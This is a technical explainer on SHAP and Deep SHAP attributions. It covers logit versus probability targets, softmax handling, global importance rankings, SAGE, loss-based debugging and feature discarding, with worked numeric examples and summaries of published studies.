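*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives the size of this gap for logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. If the mean logit is 1 and the features' contributions to the logit have standard deviations of 2 and 1, the formulas give a mean probability of about 0.64, while a logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The mean probability is lower because the sigmoid flattens as the logit rises above zero, so cases above the mean logit raise the average probability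 less than cases below the mean lower it.

### One sigmoid and one baseline

For a single baseline, the effect of the final sigmoid is simple. The Rescale rule gives the sigmoid the multiplier Δp/Δz, the change in the probability divided by the change in the logit. By the chain rule, the multiplier of feature i is

m(xᵢ, p) = m(xᵢ, z) × Δp/Δz

Multiplying both sides by xᵢ − bᵢ gives

φᵢ(p) = (Δp/Δz) × φᵢ(z)

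The fraction does not depend on i, and it is positive because the sigmoid always rises. Switching from the logit to the probability therefore multiplies every attribution by the same positive number, which preserves the features' order, signs and shares of the total. The argument does not involve the earlier layers, so it holds for a network of any depth and for the units of a projection layer. If the logit has not changed, software that uses the gradient takes p(1 − p) as the factor. The factor never exceeds 1/4, the steepest slope of the sigmoid.

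The logit z = x1 + x2 rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 5 at the input (4, 1). The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993, so the factor is 0.493/5 = 0.0987.

| Output and method | x1 | x2 | Sum | Share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, Deep SHAP and exact | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| Probability, Deep SHAP | 0.395 | 0.099 | 0.493 | 80% |
| Probability, exact | 0.372 | 0.121 | 0.493 | 75% |

The exact values in the last row are averages over the two orders. x1 adds 0.482 if it comes first and 0.262 if it comes second, while x2 adds 0.231 or 0.011. x2 adds more when it comes first because the sigmoid is steeper there, and Deep SHAP misses this for the same reason as at a ReLU. The final sigmoid can therefore introduce an error into the probability attributions even when the logit attributions are exact.

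With a single baseline, Deep SHAP ranks features the same way in logits and in probabilities, but exact Shapley values can rank them differently once there are three or more features. Suppose the baseline has a logit of 0. Without x3, adding x1 gives a logit of 2 and adding x2 leaves it at 0. With x3 present, adding x1 gives 5 and adding x2 gives 9. Averaged over the two cases, x2 adds 1 logit more than x1. In probability, x1 adds 0.187 more than x2, because logits of 5 and 9 both give probabilities close to 1.

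The result also assumes that the software applies Rescale to the sigmoid. If it uses the sigmoid's ordinary gradient instead, the factor at z = 5 is 0.0066 and the attributions shrink to (0.027, 0.007). Their proportions are still right, so a plot would look normal, but they sum to 0.033 instead of 0.493, which an additivity check would catch.

### Several baselines

Each baseline b has its own logit and probability, so it has its own factor:

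r(b) = (p − p_b) / (z − z_b)

Deep SHAP's probability attribution for feature i is the logit attribution against each baseline b, multiplied by r(b) and averaged over the background set. Baselines with a large r(b) therefore have more weight than in the logit explanation, which can change the ranking of the features. Let z = x1 + x2 again, with the input (0, 0), so p = 0.5.

| Baseline | Factor | Logit attributions | Probability attributions |
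|---|---|---|---|
| (−8, −4) | 0.042 | (8, 4) | (0.333, 0.167) |
| (0, −2) | 0.190 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.381) |
| Average | | (4, 3) | (0.167, 0.274) |

x1 leads in logits and x2 leads in probability. The distant baseline produces most of the logit credit, but almost all of its 12 logits lie where the probability is close to zero. The reversal is not due to Deep SHAP's approximation, since the exact Shapley values for the probability are (0.129, 0.311).

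Some users compute logit attributions and then rescale them to add up to the change in probability. In this example, the rescaled values would be (0.252, 0.189), which have the right sum but are in the wrong order. The correct conversion multiplies each baseline's logit attributions by that baseline's factor before averaging. This doesn't require another backward pass if the logit attributions were saved separately for each baseline.

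Kumar and Chandran measured how often the two outputs lead to different explanations. They simulated a million cases for each version of their two-feature logistic model and compared the Shapley values in log-odds with those in probability. They defined the top feature as the one with the larger absolute value.

| Mean logit | Standard deviations | Opposite signs | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
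| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |
| 1 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| 1 | 200 and 100 | 21.33% | 6.94% |

When the logits barely vary, the sigmoid is almost straight over their range, so one factor fits every comparison. Logits in the hundreds are unrealistic, so the rows with standard deviations of 2 and 1 are the most informative.

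A feature's logit and probability attributions can have opposite signs because the probability attribution also depends on how much the feature varies. In the model with a mean logit of 1, consider a person with average values for both features. Both logit attributions are zero, but the formulas give probability attributions of about 0.071 and 0.021. Kumar and Chandran explain this by reduced uncertainty. Fixing a feature at its average rules out the extreme values that would have lowered the average probability. For a person slightly below average on a feature, that feature's logit attribution is negative but its probability attribution is still positive.

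In this model, if both features are the same distance above average, their logit attributions are equal. But if the mean logit is 0, the feature that varies more gets a larger probability attribution, because learning its value removes more doubt about the outcome.

None of these disagreements could arise in this model with a single baseline. Each feature would then shift the logit by a fixed amount, so its effect on the probability would have the same sign whether it was added first or second. With two features, their ranking by magnitude would also be the same in logits and probabilities. The sign of the difference between their Shapley values depends only on which feature alone gives the higher output, the sign of their sum is the sign of the total change, and the sigmoid preserves both signs. The percentages therefore measure the effect of averaging over a population. They provide little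 evidence about networks with many interacting features, although Kumar and Chandran expect their conclusions to extend to other models.

### Saturation and the case for logits

Shrikumar and colleagues, who introduced DeepLIFT, advise explaining the logit. They give an example with p = σ(x1 + x2) and a baseline of (0, 0). When the probability is explained, x1 receives an attribution of 0.5 for the input (50, 0), and each feature receives 0.25 for (100, 100). Their text puts the output at "very close to 0" for the second input, but it is close to 1. The contribution of x1 to the logit doubles between the two inputs, while its attribution for the probability halves. The probability can rise by at most 0.5 from this baseline, so features that push it in the same direction have to share a fixed amount.

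The DeepLIFT software follows this advice. For a model that ends in a sigmoid or softmax, its default target is the layer before that final step.

The figure of 0.25 is still correct. Either feature alone would take the probability to almost 1, so each adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which makes the exact Shapley values 0.25 each. These values describe two redundant causes of one outcome. They mislead only a reader who compares attributions between inputs as if they measured the strength of the evidence.

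Logits are better suited to that purpose. With a single baseline, e raised to a feature's logit attribution is the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. In the example with attributions of 4 and 1, the features multiply the odds by 54.6 and 2.72, raising them from 1 to e⁵, or about 148. Logit attributions are also useful for rare events. If a feature raises the probability of fraud from 0.01% to 1%, its logit attribution is 4.6, but its probability attribution is only 0.0099. The small probability attribution makes the feature look negligible, which could mislead an investigator choosing which transactions to examine.

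Logits are also safer numerically. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, so converting it back to a logit gives infinity. Reading the logit directly from the network avoids this conversion.

### When a probability is the better target

The example in SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* shows how far the two outputs can diverge. Its invented model has a logit of 1 if feature A is positive, plus 100 if feature B is above 1.5. (The commentary on the page gives the threshold as 2, but the code uses 1.5.) The features are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and the background set has 500 rows. For an input where A and B are both 0, KernelExplainer gives these attributions:

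| Output | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.506 | −6.0 |
| Probability | −0.113 | −0.027 |

B's logit attribution implies that B was above the threshold in 6% of the background rows, since 6% of 100 is 6. The absence of those 100 logits dominates the logit explanation. In probability, the same absence can lower the output by at most 0.5, and only in 6% of rows, while the absence of A's single logit lowers it by up to 0.231 in about half of them. The model exists only to demonstrate the effect, so it does not indicate how often real models behave this way.

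SHAP describes the choice between logits and probabilities as one between evidence and changes in percentage. Moving from 98% to 99.99% adds about 5.3 logits but only 2 percentage points, while moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 logits and 10 percentage points. A hospital that plans staffing from expected admissions cares about percentage points, because a 10-point rise in a patient's risk adds a tenth of an expected admission, whatever the starting risk.

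Chen, Lundberg and Lee extend the backward pass through the output transformation, so that a user can explain the log-odds, the probability or the model's loss. The other argument for explaining the probability is that they consider it easier for non-technical collaborators to understand. Most people can interpret a statement that smoking raised a predicted risk by 9 percentage points, but few can interpret an increase of 0.6 log-odds. The 9 points still depend on the background set, and smoking would not necessarily add 9 points to anyone else's risk.

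Kumar and Chandran recommend choosing which output to explain based on how it will be used. A bank that estimates default rates should explain the probability, and a bank that accepts or rejects applicants should explain the decision, which is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. When Deep SHAP explains a decision, every attribution is zero if the applicant and the baseline fall on the same side of the cut-off, because the output does not change. Only baselines on the other side contribute. The attributions can also jump when a small change in the applicant's data moves the applicant across the cut-off. Kumar and Chandran found the same jumps in exact Shapley values.

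### Several classes

With several classes, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by the same factor. A feature that adds 3 to every logit therefore has no effect on the prediction, but it receives an attribution of 3 for whichever logit the user explains.

Shrikumar and colleagues remove this part by centring. If C(i, c) is the contribution of feature i to the logit of class c, and there are n classes, the centred contribution is

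C′(i, c) = C(i, c) − (1/n) × Σₖ C(i, k)

The feature that adds 3 to every class's logit now gets an attribution of zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an earlier description of DeepLIFT, did the same to the weights of the last layer, subtracting from each weight the mean over classes. Since the last layer is linear, both procedures give the same attributions.

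A user can also explain the difference between two logits. Any common addition cancels, and the difference has a clear meaning:

z_c − z_k = log(p_c / p_k)

The logit difference z_c − z_k is the evidence for class c over class k, and its attributions are those for z_c minus those for z_k. A centred logit is the average of these differences over all classes k, so it compares c with a typical alternative.

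A feature's centred contribution to a class can be positive even when the feature lowers that class's probability. Suppose three classes start with logits of 0, and a feature changes them by 1, 3 and −4. These changes have a mean of zero, so the feature's centred contribution to the first class is +1. But the probability of that class falls from 0.333 to 0.119, because most of the probability goes to the second class. The first logit minus the second falls by 2, which matches the direction of the change in probability. For an image that a network might classify as either of two animals, the difference between their logits is usually the more useful target.

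A softmax probability is harder to explain directly than a sigmoid probability, because it depends on every logit and no single factor converts the logit attributions into probability attributions. With two classes, p₁ = σ(z₁ − z₂), so the common-factor result applies to the logit difference. Whether software reproduces this result depends on its softmax rule.

In an example with two classes, both logits start at 0. Feature x1 adds 1 to both, and x2 adds 2 to the first class only. The logits become 3 and 1, and the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.881. Because x1 adds the same amount to both logits, it cannot affect this probability, so x2 should receive the whole increase of 0.381. One simple rule applies Rescale to each class separately, as if the first probability depended only on the first logit. Another splits the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and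 uses the Shapley values for the division.

| Treatment of the softmax | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale for each class | 0.127 | 0.254 | 0.381 |
| Exponentials, sum and division | −0.138 | 0.519 | 0.381 |
| Either rule, with centred logits | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Exact | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |

Both rules attribute to x1 an effect it does not have, with opposite signs, and both pass an additivity check. The split performs badly even though each of its steps follows an accurate rule, because the two exponentials grow at different average rates and the equal contributions of x1 no longer cancel. Having the network centre the logits in a linear step before the softmax solves the problem, because x1 then contributes nothing to any centred logit and no later rule can attribute an effect to it. Centring does not change the predictions, so it is an easy precaution to take when explaining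 softmax probabilities.

Packages handle softmax differently. When a model calls softmax as a function, Captum's code uses its own rule to shift the logits, then applies separate rules to the exponentials, the sum and the division. Versions of the SHAP package have used the class-by-class rule for PyTorch and a split for TensorFlow. The two-feature model above is a quick test of any installed version, since x1 should receive zero attribution.

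### A comparison that mixed the two outputs

The choice of output also complicates a well-known comparison of methods. Shrikumar and colleagues tested attributions on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8 and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 20% of the image. They then measured how far the log-odds moved from 8 towards 3. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did better than the gradient-based methods.

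Lundberg and Lee repeated the task on 20 random images with four methods. Two were the original DeepLIFT and a newer version designed to match Shapley values more closely. The others were KernelSHAP and LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. They concluded that better estimates of Shapley values performed better. But both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of the linear layer before the softmax, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained the model's output.

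The choice of output matters because the test was scored in log-odds. When a network is confident that an image is an 8, the probability of a 3 is close to zero and few single pixels can change it, so the probability attributions for 3 contain little information about which pixels to erase. Single pixels can still change the logit for 3. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained the same quantity, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. Any gap between them and the other two methods may be partly due to the choice of output.

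### Reversing a global ranking

The order of features can change across a dataset even when it cannot change within any single prediction. For example, suppose three predictions are each compared with the same baseline, whose logit is 0. In the first, only feature A differs from the baseline, and it adds 8 logits. In the second and third, only feature B differs, and it adds 2 logits each time. Every attribution is exact because a single feature accounts for each whole change.

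| Prediction | A, logit | B, logit | A, probability | B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.4997 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.381 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.167 | 0.254 |

A is twice as important as B when measured in logits, but B is about one and a half times as important as A when measured in probability. The order changes because the factor Δp/Δz is 0.062 in the first prediction, where A matters, and 0.190 in the others, so the first prediction counts for less in probability.

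Kumar and Chandran found the opposite shift in their simulations, where the feature with the larger spread had greater relative importance in probability than in log-odds. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a mean logit of 0, it was 2.00 times as important as the other feature in log-odds and 2.19 times in probability. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratio rose from 5.00 to 6.41. The order of importance never reversed in their tables.

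The two results are compatible because the features affect the output differently. In the three predictions, A rarely has an effect, but when it does, it pushes the logit far past the point where the probability saturates. B has moderate effects more often. In the simulations, both features vary in every case, and the feature with the smaller effect can change little once the other has pushed the probability near 0 or 1. Explaining probabilities can therefore give more weight to frequent moderate effects or to the most variable feature, depending on the data. This makes a published ranking hard to interpret unless readers are told whether the attributions explain logits or probabilities.

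## Averaging absolute attributions into a global ranking

The rankings that reversed between logits and probabilities all came from one formula. If φᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j in case i, and a researcher explains m cases, the mean absolute attribution of feature j is

I(j) = (1/m) × Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

The mean absolute attribution measures how far a feature typically moves the output away from the background average, in the units of the explained output. It depends on the background set, because each φᵢⱼ does, and on the set of cases being explained, because the average is taken over them.

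Without the absolute values, the score would often be useless. Explaining patient A against patient B gives the same attributions as explaining B against A, but with opposite signs. This holds for exact Shapley values and for Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule. If the same people are both explained and used as the background set, these pairs cancel and every feature's signed average is zero.

In a linear model, a feature's score is the absolute value of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from the background mean. A feature with a coefficient of 10 that lies on average 0.1 from its mean scores 1, while a feature with a coefficient of 1 that lies on average 3 from its mean scores 3. The score therefore depends on the data as well as the model, and a feature that hardly varies in the data gets a low score even if the model would respond strongly to a change in it.

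The scores also lose additivity, because opposite attributions no longer cancel. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores, as in some charts, therefore gives percentages of that sum and not of any change in the output.

### What the average hides

The absolute value removes the direction of an effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, prove that a feature can have the highest score and no overall direction at all. Their example is a model with two independent features:

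f(x) = a(x1² − 1) + c·x2

If both features follow a standard normal distribution and a = c = 1, the scores are 0.97 for x1 and 0.80 for x2. The best linear fit to the output has a slope of 1 for x2 but 0 for x1, because the output rises equally on both sides of x1 = 0. A reader who assumes the top-ranked feature increases the output would be wrong in half the cases.

The average also equates a large effect on a few cases with a small effect on many. Suppose a linear risk model adds 50 points for a rare allergy that 2% of patients have. Against a background of the same patients, the allergy's attribution is 49 points for those who have it and −1 point for everyone else, so its score is

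0.02 × 49 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.96

A symptom that adds only 3.92 points but occurs in half of the patients gets the same score as the allergy. Half of the allergy's score comes from patients who do not have it, because its absence puts them slightly below the average risk.

The global ranking also doesn't show interactions between features. The table compares the product of two features with the average of the same two features. The four inputs shown are both the explained cases and the background set, and all the values are exact.

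| Input | Attributions for x1 · x2 | Attributions for (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Mean absolute attribution | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The scores are identical, but the models rely on their features very differently. x2 alone accounts for half of the variation in the average and none of the variation in the product.

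A plot of the individual attributions would show most of this. The allergy would appear as a small cluster of points near 49, and x1² − 1 as a U-shaped curve.

### How noise raises the score

Sampling errors tend to cancel when signed attributions are averaged, but taking absolute values first prevents this. Suppose a feature's true attribution in some case is 1, and the choice of background set makes the estimate either 3 or −1 with equal probability. The two estimates average 1, the true value, but their absolute values average 2.

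The inflation is greatest for attributions close to zero. If the true attribution is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the absolute estimates average about 0.8σ. A larger background set reduces the inflation, but explaining more cases does not, because each new case has its own positive error. If attributions against single baselines have a standard deviation of 1 around a true value of zero, the expected absolute estimate is 0.08 with 100 baselines and 0.025 with 1,000.

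The upward bias is an average over the background sets that a researcher could have drawn. A single set may still lower a feature's score, because all the explained cases share that set and their errors are related. Features that the network ignores completely have no such bias, since Deep SHAP gives them exactly zero against every baseline.

Noise inflates the scores of weak features most, which makes differences in the lower part of a ranking look smaller than they are. Doubling the background set is a simple way to test for this. A score that is mostly noise should fall by about 30%, while one that reflects large, consistent attributions should hardly change.

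### Grouping before or after taking absolute values

Many reports combine several inputs, such as the columns that encode a category or the genes in a pathway, into one named feature. The feature's global score depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after summing the inputs' attributions, as it did for the embedding dimensions of a token.

Suppose a linear model of car prices has one column for red and one for blue, with weights of 3 and 2. Explaining a blue car against a red baseline gives the red column an attribution of −3 and the blue column +2. Their sum, −1, is the true effect of the colour, but adding their absolute values gives 5.

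The figure of 5 is also arbitrary because of how color is coded. If all cars are red or blue, adding 10 to both weights and subtracting 10 from the model's constant leaves every prediction the same. The attributions become −13 and 12, which still sum to −1, but their absolute values now sum to 25.

To measure how far a group of features moved the output, a researcher should therefore sum the signed attributions within each case, take the absolute value, and then average over cases. This order also limits noise. For 100 features with true attributions of zero and independent errors of standard deviation σ, the absolute value of the sum averages about 8σ, while the sum of the absolute values averages about 80σ. If the absolute values are taken first, a large group can reach the top of a ranking because of noise alone.

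Taking absolute values first measures how large the contributions of a group's individual members are, including those that offset one another, rather than the group's net effect on the prediction. This can be useful for the pixels of an image region or the time points of a signal.

### Moving the output and improving predictions

The formula for I(j) doesn't use the correct answers, so a feature scores highly if it moves the output, even in the wrong direction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, therefore distinguish mean absolute SHAP values from measures of predictive power, which quantify how much worse the model performs without a feature.

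The best-known measure of this kind is permutation importance. It shuffles one column of the data, so that each case receives the feature's value from another case, and records the increase in the model's loss (its average prediction error). In symbols, with ℓ for the loss, Y for the correct answer and Xⱼ′ for the shuffled feature, it is

E[ℓ(f(Xⱼ′, the other features), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Because it removes only one feature at a time, it does not show what a feature would contribute if others were missing too.

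SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), which Covert and colleagues introduced, applies Shapley's rule to the loss. The value of a coalition S is the reduction in loss from knowing the features in S, compared with always predicting the average output:

v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here f_S is the model's average output given the features in S, and f_∅ is its average output given no features. The SAGE value of a feature is its Shapley value in this game. The values add up to the model's total predictive power, and a feature with a negative value makes the predictions worse.

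For example, let the correct answer be Y = x1, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features, and let a badly trained model predict x1 + x2. The loss is the squared error. Predicting the average, 0, gives an expected loss of 1. The expected loss is 0 if only x1 is known, 2 if only x2 is known, and 1 if both are known. So v is 0 for no features, 1 for x1, −1 for x2 and 0 for both.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
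|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 |

The mean absolute attributions are equal because both features move the output equally. The permutation importance of x2 is zero because replacing one set of random numbers with another does not change the loss. Only SAGE shows that the model would predict better without x2. The SAGE values sum to zero, which means the model as a whole predicts no better than a constant.

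The negative value depends on when the averaging is done. SAGE averages the model's outputs over the missing features before computing the loss. Sarpong and Commey print a version that computes the loss for a single filled-in input. In the example, this version gives x1 and x2 values of 2 and 0, the same as permutation importance, because each filled-in prediction still contains the random variation of x2.

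SAGE's definition uses conditional averages, so a feature that the model never uses can receive importance through its correlation with one that the model does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE for this. In practice, Covert and colleagues sample missing features from their marginal distribution, which gives an unused feature zero importance.

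Their experiments show a smaller advantage for SAGE than the theory might suggest. They retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and measured the correlation between each subset's summed importance and the retrained model's performance. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. On a credit dataset, permutation importance was slightly ahead, 0.957 to 0.956. On handwritten digits, both reached only 0.49. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP, so it does not show how much that method loses by ignoring the correct answers.

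If Y is the model's own output and the loss is squared error, SAGE divides the output's variance among the features instead of dividing predictive power. This version of SAGE is the most similar to the mean absolute attribution, because both measure sensitivity without using the true target values. In the example above, x1 and x2 would each receive 1, half of the output's variance.

### Attributing the loss

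Deep SHAP can also explain the loss on a single case. With a single baseline, it multiplies every feature's logit attribution by the same factor, as it does for a final sigmoid. Here the factor is ΔL/Δz, where L is the loss on a yes-or-no outcome and z is the logit. The factor is negative if the correct answer is yes, because a higher logit then means a smaller loss, and positive if the correct answer is no. A feature's loss attribution is therefore negative if the feature pushed the logit toward the correct answer and positive if it pushed the logit away.

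Chen, Lundberg and Lee used this to look for a data error in NHANES, a series of American health surveys. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model to predict mortality on the first five survey cycles, from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on the next three. In the last two cycles, 2011 to 2014, they deliberately converted body weight from kilograms to pounds. The model, trained on weights in kilograms, therefore received a value of 176 for a person of 80 kg.

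The output attributions for weight were skewed in the altered cycles, but their overall shape still resembled that of the training data. The researchers judged that the error would have been hard to notice without colouring the points by survey cycle. A tree model treats all values above its highest threshold alike, which may be why the inflated weights did not produce very unusual attributions. The output attributions could not show that the model was now making mistakes because of weight.

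The loss attributions clearly revealed the false weights among people who had died. Many of these people had large positive attributions for weight, meaning that the false weights had increased the prediction error. Higher weight lowered the predicted risk in this model, so the false weights made correct predictions of survival more confident, and the problem remained hidden among survivors.

The shape of the loss adds to the contrast. Suppose the false weight lowers a person's logit from −2 to −3. The usual cross-entropy loss then rises by 0.92 if the person died, but falls by only 0.08 if the person survived. When most people survive, averaging over everyone could hide the increase among those who died, so plotting the two groups separately is useful.

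The same method also revealed a problem with blood lead that nobody had planted. The feature's attributions to the output looked similar in the training and test data, but its attributions to the loss were much higher in the test data. To check this, the researchers replaced the blood lead values of the ten people with the highest loss attributions in each set, and the effect on performance was larger in the test set. This supports the claim that blood lead contributed to the model's poorer results on later surveys, though ten people per set is a small sample.

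To get a global score from loss attributions, a researcher should average them with their signs, because absolute values would again mix features that improve the predictions with features that worsen them. The signed average is close to SAGE with its sign reversed, apart from where to average over missing features. Covert and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of debugging with SAGE. When they converted call lengths in the bank data from minutes to seconds or hours, the feature's SAGE value changed visibly.

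Both approaches need the correct answers. For a mortality model these arrive years after the prediction, and until then only output attributions are available.

### Dropping features with small scores

Researchers often discard features with small mean absolute attributions, assuming that these features have little effect on the model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this assumption can fail even when the mean is zero and the Shapley values are exact.

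The counterexample by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has two features whose values always lie on a ring in the plane. The output on the ring depends on the first feature, yet that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because the marginal value function also evaluates the model at mixed points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to choose the outputs there so that the contributions cancel.

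A ring of just four points is enough to check the effect by hand. Let the data consist of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often, and let

f(x) = x1(1 − 4x2²)

At all four points the output equals x1, so x1 alone determines every prediction on real data. The Shapley values nevertheless give x1 nothing.

| Data point | Output | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
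| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the point (1, 0), with the four points as the background set, adding x1 first means evaluating the model at x1 = 1 with x2 values of 0, 0, 1 and −1. The outputs are 1, 1, −3 and −3, so the average output falls from 0 to −1. Adding x1 second raises the average output from 0 to 1. The contributions of −1 and +1 cancel, so x2 receives the whole output.

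Exact cancellation of this kind needs a contrived function, but partial cancellation is possible in ordinary models because training does little to control a network's outputs far from the data. Cancellation can also be deliberate. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, exploited the same evaluations to make an unfair model look fair.

The remedy is to compute the score on the combinations of feature values that the value function already uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all the points that arise when each feature varies independently over its own range. By their Theorem 6, feature j has a Shapley value of zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model does not depend on j anywhere in it. The real data lie inside the extended support, so a feature whose Shapley value is zero throughout it is also irrelevant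 to the real data.

To sample from this larger set, a researcher shuffles each column separately, then uses the shuffled rows both as the background and as the cases to explain. In the four-point example, a quarter of the shuffled rows are corners such as (1, 1), where x1 has an attribution of 2 or −2. The score for x1 therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, which reveals the dependence.

In practice scores are small but not zero, and Theorem 11 covers this case for models with outputs between 0 and 1. If there are d features and the score of feature j on shuffled data is at most ε, then some function g that does not use feature j satisfies

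average of (f(x) − g(x))² < d²ε

where the average is also over shuffled data. With 20 features, the factor d² is 400. Since predicting a constant 0.5 already keeps the squared difference below or equal to 0.25, the bound is informative only for scores under 0.000625. To guarantee a typical difference of at most 0.1, the score would have to be 0.000025. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but few features in real models would pass so strict a threshold.

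The bound applies to probabilities but not directly to logits, which have no fixed range. It limits the average difference on shuffled data, and the difference on real data can be larger if the real combinations of feature values are rare among the shuffled ones. It also covers only one feature at a time, so it doesn't justify deleting twenty weak features together.

Neither theorem covers Deep SHAP. Both apply to exact Shapley values, and Theorem 12 extends the bound to KernelSHAP with an extra term for sampling error. The proofs rely on both methods combining coalition values in a fixed linear way, but Deep SHAP's backward pass does not compute coalition values. Deep SHAP can give zero to a feature that matters even where the exact Shapley value is positive, as it did for x1 in the network that computes the smaller of two numbers.

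Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features. Sarpong and Commey, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, point out that Shapley's axioms do not guarantee that a score is suitable for selecting a subset of features. A small Deep SHAP score is a reason to test a feature by retraining the network without it and comparing the two networks' errors on held-out data. This test also shows whether other features can make up for its absence.

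### Adding direction and stability

Kim, Choi and colleagues report some of what the score hides. They still use mean absolute SHAP values to choose the top features, but add a linear regression of the model's output on those features. Their φ-table lists each feature's score, rank and regression coefficient, with the coefficient's confidence interval and p-value. They also report two measures for the whole table. Fidelity is the share of the output's variance that the regression explains. Stability measures how little the coefficients change when the researchers resample the explained cases, with 1 meaning no change.

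In a synthetic test with known effects, 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction, because they acted through curved relationships, interactions or correlation with other features. The regression recovered the right sign for every feature that had a clear direction, and assigned a false direction to about 7% of the rest.

Kim and colleagues then explained random forests trained on seven public datasets. Three of them show how the added columns can disagree.

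| Dataset | Selected features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bike Sharing | 64% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| California Housing | 88% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

For the power plant, a ranking with plus and minus signs would fairly summarize the model. For bike rentals, the regression misses most of what the model does. For house prices, the regression fits fairly well, but its coefficients vary considerably between resamples, so their individual sizes are unreliable.

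Kim and colleagues state that their confidence intervals do not account for the selection of features by SHAP. The intervals also treat the trained model as fixed, so they leave out variation between training runs. Because a researcher can compute the model's output for every available case, explaining more cases will eventually make almost any nonzero slope statistically significant. Kim and colleagues report the mean absolute attribution without an interval, although a small background set could have inflated it.

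### An example from brain recordings

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, show how many of these choices one ranking can involve. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish 70 people with major depressive disorder from 70 healthy people. Each input was a two-second segment of EEG, with 400 time points from each of 19 electrodes. They split the participants into five folds and trained one network per fold. Average accuracy was 91% when each network was tested on participants excluded from its training.

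The electrode ranking comes from applying Deep SHAP to 4,000 test segments, with 40 random training segments per fold as the background. The absolute attributions were averaged over the time points of each segment, combined across each person's segments, and then averaged over the folds. The final values therefore combine five networks, and a network with generally larger attributions has more influence on them.

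They did the same with four other methods and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of electrodes, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and GradCAM | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients and permutation importance | 0.89 |
| GradCAM and permutation importance | 0.87 |
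| Deep SHAP and each of the other methods | 0.36 to 0.44 |

A tau of 0.4 means that Deep SHAP agreed with another method on about 70% of the pairs, compared with about 95% for a tau of 0.9. Šarčević and Frid attribute the difference to the assumptions behind each method.

But the set-ups also differed in other ways. For integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline, the researchers used a baseline of zeros or artificial noise instead of real segments, and explained only correctly classified positive cases. GradCAM locates important moments but not electrodes, so they added a gradient-based score for the electrodes. This makes its close agreement with integrated gradients less surprising. Running all the methods on the same segments, with the same baselines where possible, would show how much of the disagreement comes from Deep SHAP itself.

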